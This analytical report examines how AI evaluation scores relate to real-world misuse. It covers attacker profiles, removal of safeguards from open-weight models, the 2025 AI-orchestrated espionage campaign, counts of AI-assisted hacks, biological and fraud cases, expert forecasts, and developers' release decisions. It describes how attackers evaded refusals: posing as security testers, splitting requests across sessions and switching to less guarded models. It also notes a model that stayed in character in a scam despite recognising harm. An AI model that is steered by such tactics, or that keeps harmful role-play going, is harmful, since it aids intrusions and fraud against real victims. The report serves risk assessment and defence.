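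Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Of 12 developers' frameworks, a few are fairly specific about attackers. The AI company Magic, for example, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions. Without them, nobody can tell whether an attack of 500 steps, or one repeated 96 times, represents the attackers a developer is worried about.

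For tampering, however, the most skilled person willing to share the result may matter more than the typical attacker. Suppose that 1,000 people try to remove a model's safeguards, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and publishing the altered model. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Novices can then download the altered copy, so a defence that stops 99.5% of attempts could fail to protect against them, even though few could have broken it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

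### Openness and caution

Open release has substantial benefits. Organisations can adapt a model and run it without sending private data to another company, and control over AI is less concentrated. Outsiders can also examine a model in ways that a hosted service doesn't permit. For example, the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Because TAR's developers had published the weights, Qi and colleagues could show that it was weaker than claimed.

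Supporters also argue that wide access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. Zhang doubts this will remain true in cybersecurity, where defenders have to guard every route because an attacker needs only one success. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage in the short term.

The case for releasing a model is strongest when it is no more capable than other open models, because withholding it would deny people its benefits and barely hinder attackers. Caution makes the most sense for the first open model with a dangerous ability. A developer that underestimates the danger can't withdraw the copies or add a filter later, and current evidence gives little reason to rely on built-in safeguards.

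Casper and colleagues discuss staged release as a middle option between publishing a model's weights immediately and withholding them. The developer first gives access to a limited group or through a service it controls, and watches for unexpected uses. It publishes the weights only afterwards, so it can change its mind before then. The UK and US governments have recognised withholding the weights of frontier models as one of the strongest available safeguards, but according to Zhang there is still no clear mechanism for deciding when to withhold them.

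## Records of misuse in the field

The tests described so far measure models, safeguards or volunteers. Records of misuse cover people who tried to do harm with a model, so they are the main evidence on the third stage of the chain, whether anyone attempts harm. Some also describe the resulting damage. The records include only misuse that an organisation could notice and chose to write down, so they are not a random sample.

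### Who notices what

AI developers can read much of what their customers type, so they often learn of misuse before there is a victim. They rarely learn what happens next, and they can't observe attackers who use another company's model or run a downloaded one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the account but not switch off the system.

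Security firms start from the break-in, so they know the damage but rarely have the attacker's prompts, and they often have to infer AI use from the code left behind. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) describes one such inference. Google stopped a criminal group from exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and the group's code contained tutorial-style comments and other patterns typical of AI. If the attackers had deleted the comments, the case might never have counted as AI misuse.

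Police can seize a phone and read the conversations on it, but only once they have a suspect. Their cases come mostly from failed plots or solved crimes. A civil lawsuit may appear sooner, but it contains one side's allegations.

Incident databases collect what the other sources and the press have published. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions. Such labels can overstate AI's role in harm. In OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the autonomous attacks failed at login barriers, and the attacker got in by conventional manual methods. The entry still includes an AI-generated explanation that the AI system "directly and indirectly led to harm".

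Databases also differ in which incidents they include. The AI Incident Database has an entry for agents' unsanctioned actions during AISI's evaluations, where no user meant any harm, so its total includes more than misuse.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest detailed study of misuse from inside a developer. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It therefore probably underrepresents accounts that Anthropic caught early, before their owners had revealed much.

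Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a breached network. Four in five accounts used the coding agent Claude Code, but an account's risk was not detectably related to whether it used an agent, a chat window or a direct connection to the model.

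Guru and colleagues scored that risk on their own scale from 0 to 100, adding three elements: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional security formulas multiply such elements, as the five-stage example did, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail.

The choice between multiplying and averaging matters most when one element is missing. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who accidentally produces working self-spreading malware while experimenting with a coding agent. Suppose the elements have equal weight and this user scores 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for potential impact. Multiplying gives 0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, while averaging gives 0.6, or 60 out of 100. An investigator would want to know about this user but would miss the case by relying on the multiplied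 score.

Addition suits that purpose, but it means that a score of 60 does not indicate a 60% chance of harm or twice the damage of a score of 30. An account can score highly without having any victims, because the score includes potential impact. Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not predictions of whether an attack will succeed.

### A riskier group of attackers, or better detection

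The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six. Guru and colleagues see the increase as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 (33.5/66.5) to 1.28 (56.1/43.9). If the real mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a big improvement for half a year, though not impossible for a company that was building new detection tools at the time.

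The techniques changed as one would expect if the shift were real. Searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and phishing, a common way to get in, fell by 8.6%. But these changes are modest, and the typical account used 16 techniques in each half of the year. The rise is probably partly real, but its size is uncertain.

Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill is only weakly related to risk. After they removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation between the number of techniques an account used and the score was 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's explanation is that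 the model now supplies abilities that attackers used to need themselves.

This is plausible, but the correlations cover only people who got caught. If investigators notice an account only when its user is obviously skilled or its requests are alarming, the data will omit unskilled users with mild requests. Skill and risk will then seem less closely related than they are among all attackers. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding detection.

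Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this gap may come from the scoring itself, because lateral movement is among the activities that Guru and colleagues weight most heavily. An independent check would compare lateral movement with an outcome outside the score, such as the number of networks each attacker broke into.

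One group received the maximum score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had Claude carry out most of the attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and attributed its campaign to the Chinese state. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

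The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Most tasks looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. A person approved each major escalation. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review.

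Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the attack. This is a share of the effort, so it doesn't show how much of the result was due to AI. If the attack would have failed without a person to pick the targets and check the findings, the remaining 10% to 20% was essential. The checking was needed because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

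Outsiders have had trouble verifying the account. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report, saying that the techniques were ordinary and that it contained no indicators of compromise. These indicators are traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, defenders can't tell whether they were victims too, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

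Counting mentions of the campaign adds little evidence. The AI Incident Database lists many news stories about it under a single incident, and OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) takes the 80% to 90% figure from press coverage. Both largely repeat what Anthropic said. Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it does publish indicators for several of its cases.

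### A count of published attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* collects cyberattacks since January 2023 in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built it to find out how much attackers really use AI, according to Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had 289 entries:

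| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the 92 cases in the third column, AI ran the attack on its own (25) or semi-autonomously (67). In the other 197 cases, it assisted a person, for example by cloning a voice or writing a script.

These are counts of published reports, "which is not the same as what happened", according to the site. Security firms and journalists may have become more interested in AI, which could explain much of the growth in the total but less of the change in the mix. Between 2025 and 2026, reported attacks in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 to 98, about one and a half times, while those in which AI did some of the work rose sixfold. A general rise in publicity would have raised both by about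 the same factor. Special interest in autonomous attacks could still have produced the difference, and the espionage campaign gave investigators a good reason to look for them.

The strength of the evidence also varies. The site grades 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers, while 201 depend on one. Miessler admits missing some attacks and getting others wrong.

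A companion index lists 154 open-source tools that turn models into hacking agents. Investigators have linked 14 of them to real attacks, and seven to confirmed breaches. The others may be unused, or used by people who haven't been caught.

An attack can be more autonomous without being a new kind of attack. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reviews security firms' reports released that August and finds that AI was speeding up existing methods such as phishing and the use of stolen passwords. Abuse of identity or access rights figured in 75% of completed investigations.

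The damage can still be large. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes extortionists who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks, starting on 25 September. They got into about 100 companies for about $5,000 in tokens, or $50 per breach.

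### Biological, chemical and other violent cases

Records of violent misuse should distinguish between asking a model for help, attempting an attack and completing one. Most recorded cases involve only asking, and some of the people who asked may have had no violent aim.

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biological cases, and Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish any. They involve working scientists who reached Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Three cases involve viruses and two involve venoms or toxins, and all the work could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it reports no release and no victims.

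The amount of help the models gave varied widely. In one virus case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the requests that the company first investigated. In another, they limited a bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for a user in about an hour. The classifiers did little to hinder the toxin work, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' research on new compounds.

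In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact to them, which seems right. He also writes that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The report as a whole supports that, but the biological cases support only the weaker claim that scientists in sensitive fields are evading access controls. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

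A clearer attempt involved conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

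The evidence of chemical misuse is weaker. PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, who says ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. Police have investigated, but neither the lawsuit nor the investigation establishes what ChatGPT's responses contained or whether they made a difference.

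Reports of chatbot use in two foiled terrorist plots are somewhat better supported. *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*, an opinion article in The Daily Wire, reports that a 17-year-old whom French police arrested in 2025 had repeatedly used ChatGPT while planning attacks, and that his lawyer confirmed this. Singapore's government said that another 17-year-old, detained in 2024, had used a chatbot to write a pledge of allegiance to the Islamic State group and an attack manifesto.

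Neither case establishes uplift. A manifesto is easy to write without a model, and a teenager who uses a chatbot for homework may well use it for a plot too. To show that the model mattered, investigators would need to identify a step that the suspect failed at, or would have failed at, without it. Such a step could appear in chat logs, because people tend to describe what they are stuck on, but prosecutors have little reason to look for one if they can prove the plot anyway.

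### Fraud and impersonation

Tests for catastrophic risk barely cover many of the recorded harms. A model's virology score, for example, has no bearing on scams or faked videos. All five 2023 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* involve a cloned voice or a faked face. MIT's analysis of the AI Incident Database finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents.

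Text models contribute to fraud too. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The apps charged for messages and matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users met roughly three AI personas for every real person. The studio hired gig workers for video calls, which Claude could not make.

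The scheme required no dangerous knowledge or hacking skill. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and none of the conversations revealed how the studio made its money. A refusal test that grades single replies would probably have found nothing wrong. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

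A framework that covers only catastrophes can reasonably leave fraud to other policies. But it is most feasible to check whether test scores predict real-world harm when the harm is frequent, as fraud is. Developers have published few tests of how well a model can run a romance scam, so there are hardly any scores to compare with the most plentiful data on harm.

### What test scores would have led one to expect

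The field records are consistent with the tests, which indicated that hacking would become a practical problem before biological attacks. Tests of agents found fast progress in hacking, while the Active Site trial found that AI gave novices little or no help in the laboratory. In the field, there are hundreds of reported cyberattacks and no known biological attack among Anthropic's cases. But hackers were common before AI and biological attackers were rare, so the same pattern would have appeared even if models had been equally useful to both.

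The rise in reported attacks is also consistent with the growth in measured autonomy. Reports of attacks in which AI did some of the work rose sixfold from 2025 to 2026, and AISI's revised estimate was that the time horizon for hacking tasks grew 5.9-fold in a year. As far as anyone knows, the two figures are close only by coincidence. A longer time horizon could lead to many more attacks, to more ambitious attacks by the same people, or to no change if those people are satisfied with the models they have.

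The espionage campaign took place about seven months before any model finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, so a developer that treated an unfinished range as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

The mismatch has at least two causes. AISI's agents worked alone, whereas the spies could correct Claude's mistakes before they added up. The spies also needed only a few successes. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into any one network would have about a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts.

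The same reasoning applies to the autumn campaign, in which the agents got into about 8% of the targets. In a ten-attempt evaluation, an agent with an 8% success rate would fail every attempt 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The real sites were not equally well defended, and the agents probably got into the weakest ones. A criminal with 1,200 targets benefits from whichever is easiest, but a range measures success against only one network, chosen by the evaluators.

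The most capable models also weren't the ones that appeared most in the recorded misuse. Apart from one case of a rival lab copying a model's abilities, none of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class. Anthropic credits their safeguards, and it had also kept some of these models from the general public. The report covers only the most notable cases, so it can't be used to work out a misuse rate for each model. Still, capability scores alone would have pointed to the wrong models. Price, access and safeguards seem to matter at least as much.

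Tests of refusals better predicted misuse in the field. BioSecBench-Refusal had suggested that safeguards respond to how a request sounds. Much the same happened when an Iranian attacker asked Claude for help with malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker split the work into innocent-looking pieces over several sessions. A test that counts single replies would have recorded the 90% refusal rate but missed this inconsistency.

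The records also include examples of blocked users switching to other models. The platform in Anthropic's first biological case automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The attacker in the DeepSeek case chose that model because other companies' controls had blocked similar misuse. The autonomous attacks then failed, which suggests that switching can leave an attacker worse off.

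### Data that would allow a proper test

To find out whether test scores predict misuse, researchers would need to know how many people used each model. Suppose one model finishes a range in 20% of attempts and appears in 40 attacks, while its successor finishes in 60% of attempts and appears in 60 attacks. Attacks rose with the score, but if the first model had 10 million users and the second had 30 million, attacks per million users fell from four to two. Anthropic reports neither the number of accounts behind its 832 nor the total it banned for cyber misuse, so nobody outside the company can calculate such a rate.

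Researchers would also need to know which model the attackers used. *AI Hacking Incidents* names a model in only 119 of its 289 cases. Without the model's name and version, researchers have no score to compare with the attack.

Estimating AI's effect would also require data on attacks made without it. If a criminal group breached 20 companies a year before it adopted AI and 25 a year afterwards, AI may have added only five, and attributing all 25 to it would then overstate its effect fivefold. Failed attempts matter too, because the success rate can't be calculated from breaches alone. Forlini's account is unusually useful because it gives the number of sites attacked as well as the number breached.

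Some of the unrecorded attacks could be estimated by comparing lists, as ecologists do when they count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. If a developer's list has n₁ attacks, a security firm's list has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

If one list has 100 attacks, the other has 80, and 20 are on both, the estimated total is 400. The lists contain 160 different attacks, so 240 would be on neither. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an attack's chance of being on the other. Large attacks are likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low, and an attack using a downloaded model could never appear on the developer's list. Nobody can do this rough calculation with Anthropic's published data, because Anthropic has removed the details that would identify the attackers.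 A trusted third party, such as a government agency, could match the lists privately and publish only the totals.

A change in capability alone is the hardest thing to observe, because a developer that releases a stronger model usually also adds safeguards, improves its detection and changes the price. Any of these can alter the number of recorded attacks. Developers could help by recording when each change took effect and by re-examining a fixed sample of old accounts with each new detection method. Re-examining the accounts would show directly how much of a rise like the one from 33.5% to 56.1% came from better detection.

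## Expert forecasts that link test results to harm

Developers have to choose safeguards before there is data linking test scores to misuse, so somebody must judge how much harm a measured ability is likely to cause. Past records are of limited help for catastrophes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They add that analysts haven't thought of many of the events that would need a probability. The paper therefore proposes inventing and refining scenarios as well as estimating how likely each one is.

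The US government has for years required insurers to do something similar by pricing hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

To connect such judgements to a test, researchers ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if the test gives a particular result. For example, a sailor might forecast a 60% chance of a gale tomorrow if the barometer falls sharply tonight. If the barometer stays steady, nobody can score the forecast because its condition wasn't met. The forecast also doesn't imply that the barometer causes gales, and pushing the needle back up wouldn't prevent one.

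The same ambiguity affects forecasts about AI. Experts may expect more harm after a high virology score because the knowledge itself helps attackers, or because the score is a sign that AI is advancing faster than they thought. Removing the knowledge from that one model would reduce the risk in the first case but do little in the second.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Researchers can rarely check forecasts about biological risk against an outcome, but Active Site's laboratory trial of novices let them do so for one step. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people what percentage of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without models. The superforecasters in the table are people with a record of accurate predictions.

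| Group | Internet only | Models and internet | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts are medians. The other 30 respondents were biosecurity experts, and their median forecasts fell between those in the first two rows. Most respondents overestimated how well both groups of novices would do. The superforecasters came closest, but their forecast for the group with models was three times too high.

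The virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do in a laboratory, but the last column shows that they expected models to make less difference than the other groups did. The trial's combined estimate of the risk ratio for the core tasks was 1.32, almost exactly the ratio of the virologists' medians. That may be luck, since the estimate's interval also includes 2.0 and 2.3, and the ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the ratio a typical respondent had in mind. But a framework that depends on uplift needs the ratio, and the group that best forecasts success rates isn't necessarily the best at forecasting uplift.

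Respondents also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of answers became much narrower.

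This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Respondents saw the trial results and their colleagues' answers together, so some may have changed their answers to match the group rather than because of the results. Showing half of them only the results would have separated the two effects.

### Why five times the uplift gave twice the risk

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how their forecasts would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found more uplift. In this scenario, 25% of novices with models succeeded and still only 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift. The median forecast probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

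Total risk rises by less than the trial result if some of the risk doesn't pass through the stage that the trial measures, if the trial captures only part of that stage, or if another stage changes in response. The other obstacles an attacker faces don't explain the gap, because low probabilities at those stages don't shrink the ratio, as the five-stage example showed.

There are clearly other routes. The Institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and trained attackers may need little help. Suppose that a share w of the original risk comes from novices and rises in proportion to their success, while the rest stays fixed. An uplift of u then multiplies the total risk by

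1 − w + wu.

With u = 5 and a rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, w is one third. When respondents assumed that 50% of participants succeeded, ten times the original 5%, their median forecast was 1.3%, close to the 0.3% × (2/3 + 10/3) = 1.2% that this simple model gives. Respondents never stated a value for w, and because their medians are rounded, anything from about a fifth to a half would fit the first answer. Still, their forecasts are roughly what we would expect if they attributed about a third of the risk to novices like those in the trial.

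The other two explanations may also contribute. Participants in the trial had a working laboratory and models without the usual safety classifiers, so real attackers might gain less. Respondents may have expected a fivefold result to alarm companies and governments into tightening safeguards before 2028. The survey offers some evidence that the link weakens after a virus is made, since most respondents thought success in the trial would be closely associated with the ability to make an influenza virus but less closely with outbreaks.

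Doubling a small probability can still matter a great deal. The increase from 0.3% to 0.7% means 400 more expected deaths a year if an outbreak kills 100,000 people.

### A condition that came true early

An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute covered a wider set of tests. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Over three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

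| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are fairly demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, while major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to screen both customers and orders. Experts thought this package would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, (1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3). Their estimate assumes that no frontier models have open weights. Open-weight models already outscore virologists on the VCT, and a new rule could not recall them, though it could still apply to a future model that gave novices much more practical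 help.

The order of the forecasts in the second and third rows is surprising, because the written test has the higher forecast even though half of non-experts being able to make a virus is far closer to harm. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it could also reflect timing. The survey asked about test results in early 2026, and experts might have taken an AI matching the virologists so soon as a sign that much stronger systems would exist by 2028.

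Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts put the probability of an epidemic at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the team. The overall probability must be at least the probability of that test result multiplied by the probability of an epidemic given the result, so a consistent forecaster could give the result at most a 20% chance (0.3/1.5).

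Parry and colleagues' respondents, whom the Institute surveyed after o3 had met the condition, gave a median forecast of 0.3%. The first panel's forecast had been 1.5%, for a slightly narrower outcome. Different people took part in the second survey, and some may not have known about o3's score. The first panel may also have reacted more strongly to a hypothetical result than experts did to the real one. A developer that had adopted 1.5% as its estimate would have relied on a number that the next survey did not reproduce.

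Forecasts based on practical ability were more consistent between the two panels. The first panel estimated 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and the second estimated 1.3% if half of the trial's participants succeeded. This is a reason to give more weight to forecasts tied to what people can do with a model than to those tied to a question-and-answer score, but only a modest one, because the conditions differ and the same organisation ran both surveys.

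Experts in the first survey underestimated how soon models would beat virologists on a test, while the later panel overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Both errors could have arisen because success on the test translated into practical help less readily than specialists assumed.

### Nine predictions about the first major attack

The Institute asked how likely harm is if a test gives a certain result. In an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors start instead from the harm. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may occur.

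"Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper says the group took these figures from definitions in some frontier AI laws. Casper also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

If this is right, the capability score of the strongest closed model is less informative than repeated tests of refusal robustness on closed models and capability tests on open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Evaluators also need to compare models across developers, because an attacker can choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse.

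Refusal tests would also make Casper's expectation easier to check. After an attack with a closed model, almost anyone would call its safeguards poor, so the prediction would almost certainly be judged correct. If an independent group had already published the model's refusal scores and how long specialists took to jailbreak it, readers could see whether the safeguards had looked weak before the attack.

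The predictions cover how an attack would happen, not how likely one is. They also leave out attacks with guns or ordinary explosives, for which AI may already be more useful. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional threats as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in West Africa, describe using AI for years. Juelich also cites a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

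CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This is compatible with the Belfer predictions, since a gradual trend can include one very damaging attack. But if CSIS is right, a framework triggered only by a major biological or cyber event could miss most of the harm.

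### How far to trust the forecasts

The panels are small, and chance could explain many of the differences within them. In the trial study, the virologists' forecasts for novices with models differed from everyone else's with a P value of 0.065, and the differences between superforecasters and specialists were weaker still. When Parry and colleagues resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order in more than three quarters of the samples. Superforecasters are therefore likely, but not certain, to do best again.

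Larger panels exist, such as the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although that study aimed to prioritise risks. More respondents would reduce the effect of chance, but not of a mistake that most of them share, such as overestimating what novices would achieve. Recruitment could also have biased the first survey, which drew partly on biosecurity think tanks and workshops. These probably attract people who take the danger seriously, but the generalist forecasters gave similar answers, which makes this less of a worry.

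More seriously, nobody can score the most important forecasts in time to use them. Suppose one forecaster gives an outbreak a probability of 0.3% a year and another gives 1.5%. A year without an outbreak favours the first by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012 to 1. It would take nearly 250 such years to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A single outbreak would favour the second by five to one, but if it came from a laboratory accident, we might learn nothing about AI from it.

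Forecasters' accuracy on easier questions is limited evidence of their accuracy on outbreak risk. The 15 people who predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the full sample. But all their scored predictions concerned one trial, and someone can judge novices' laboratory skills well without knowing much about terrorists or epidemics.

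Small changes in a question's wording can also alter what counts. If a question about outbreaks includes accidents, the forecast probability will be higher but less relevant to misuse, and a forecast for 2028 is of little use for judging a model that appears in 2029. The Belfer predictions need a rule for when an attack is "AI-enabled". If terrorists use a chatbot only to translate a message, most people would probably say the attack isn't AI-enabled, but many cases will be harder to decide.

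The main argument for explicit forecasts is that developers will rely on judgement anyway, and a number is easier to challenge than a phrase. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflict among smaller powers is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. A rise of 1% and a tenfold rise would both fit that conclusion. With the Institute's forecasts, by contrast, a critic can see that a panel wrongly expected models to match virologists only after 2030, or ask why the forecasts link more risk to success on a written test than to a practical skill.

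Forecasts can also estimate what a decision would change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. The first survey's questions about safeguards address this directly, but no one has yet tested the answers.

Researchers can correct forecasts fastest if each survey includes outcomes that they can observe soon. Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The recount of the cloning task suggests that these forecasts may be too low, since newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled participants' designs. A repeat trial could show within months whether the forecasters had overcorrected.

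## How frameworks turn measurements into decisions

Developers have to make decisions before researchers can check these forecasts. Three decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and November 2026 show how much the companies relied on judgement as well as test results.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under its baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3, which it had never used for a release before. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

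Anthropic's evidence included uplift trials. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons (Perrigo, 2025). This comparison doesn't show at what point such help becomes "significant".

Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It wrote in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the new protections. It applied them because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg). Its policy required stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it.

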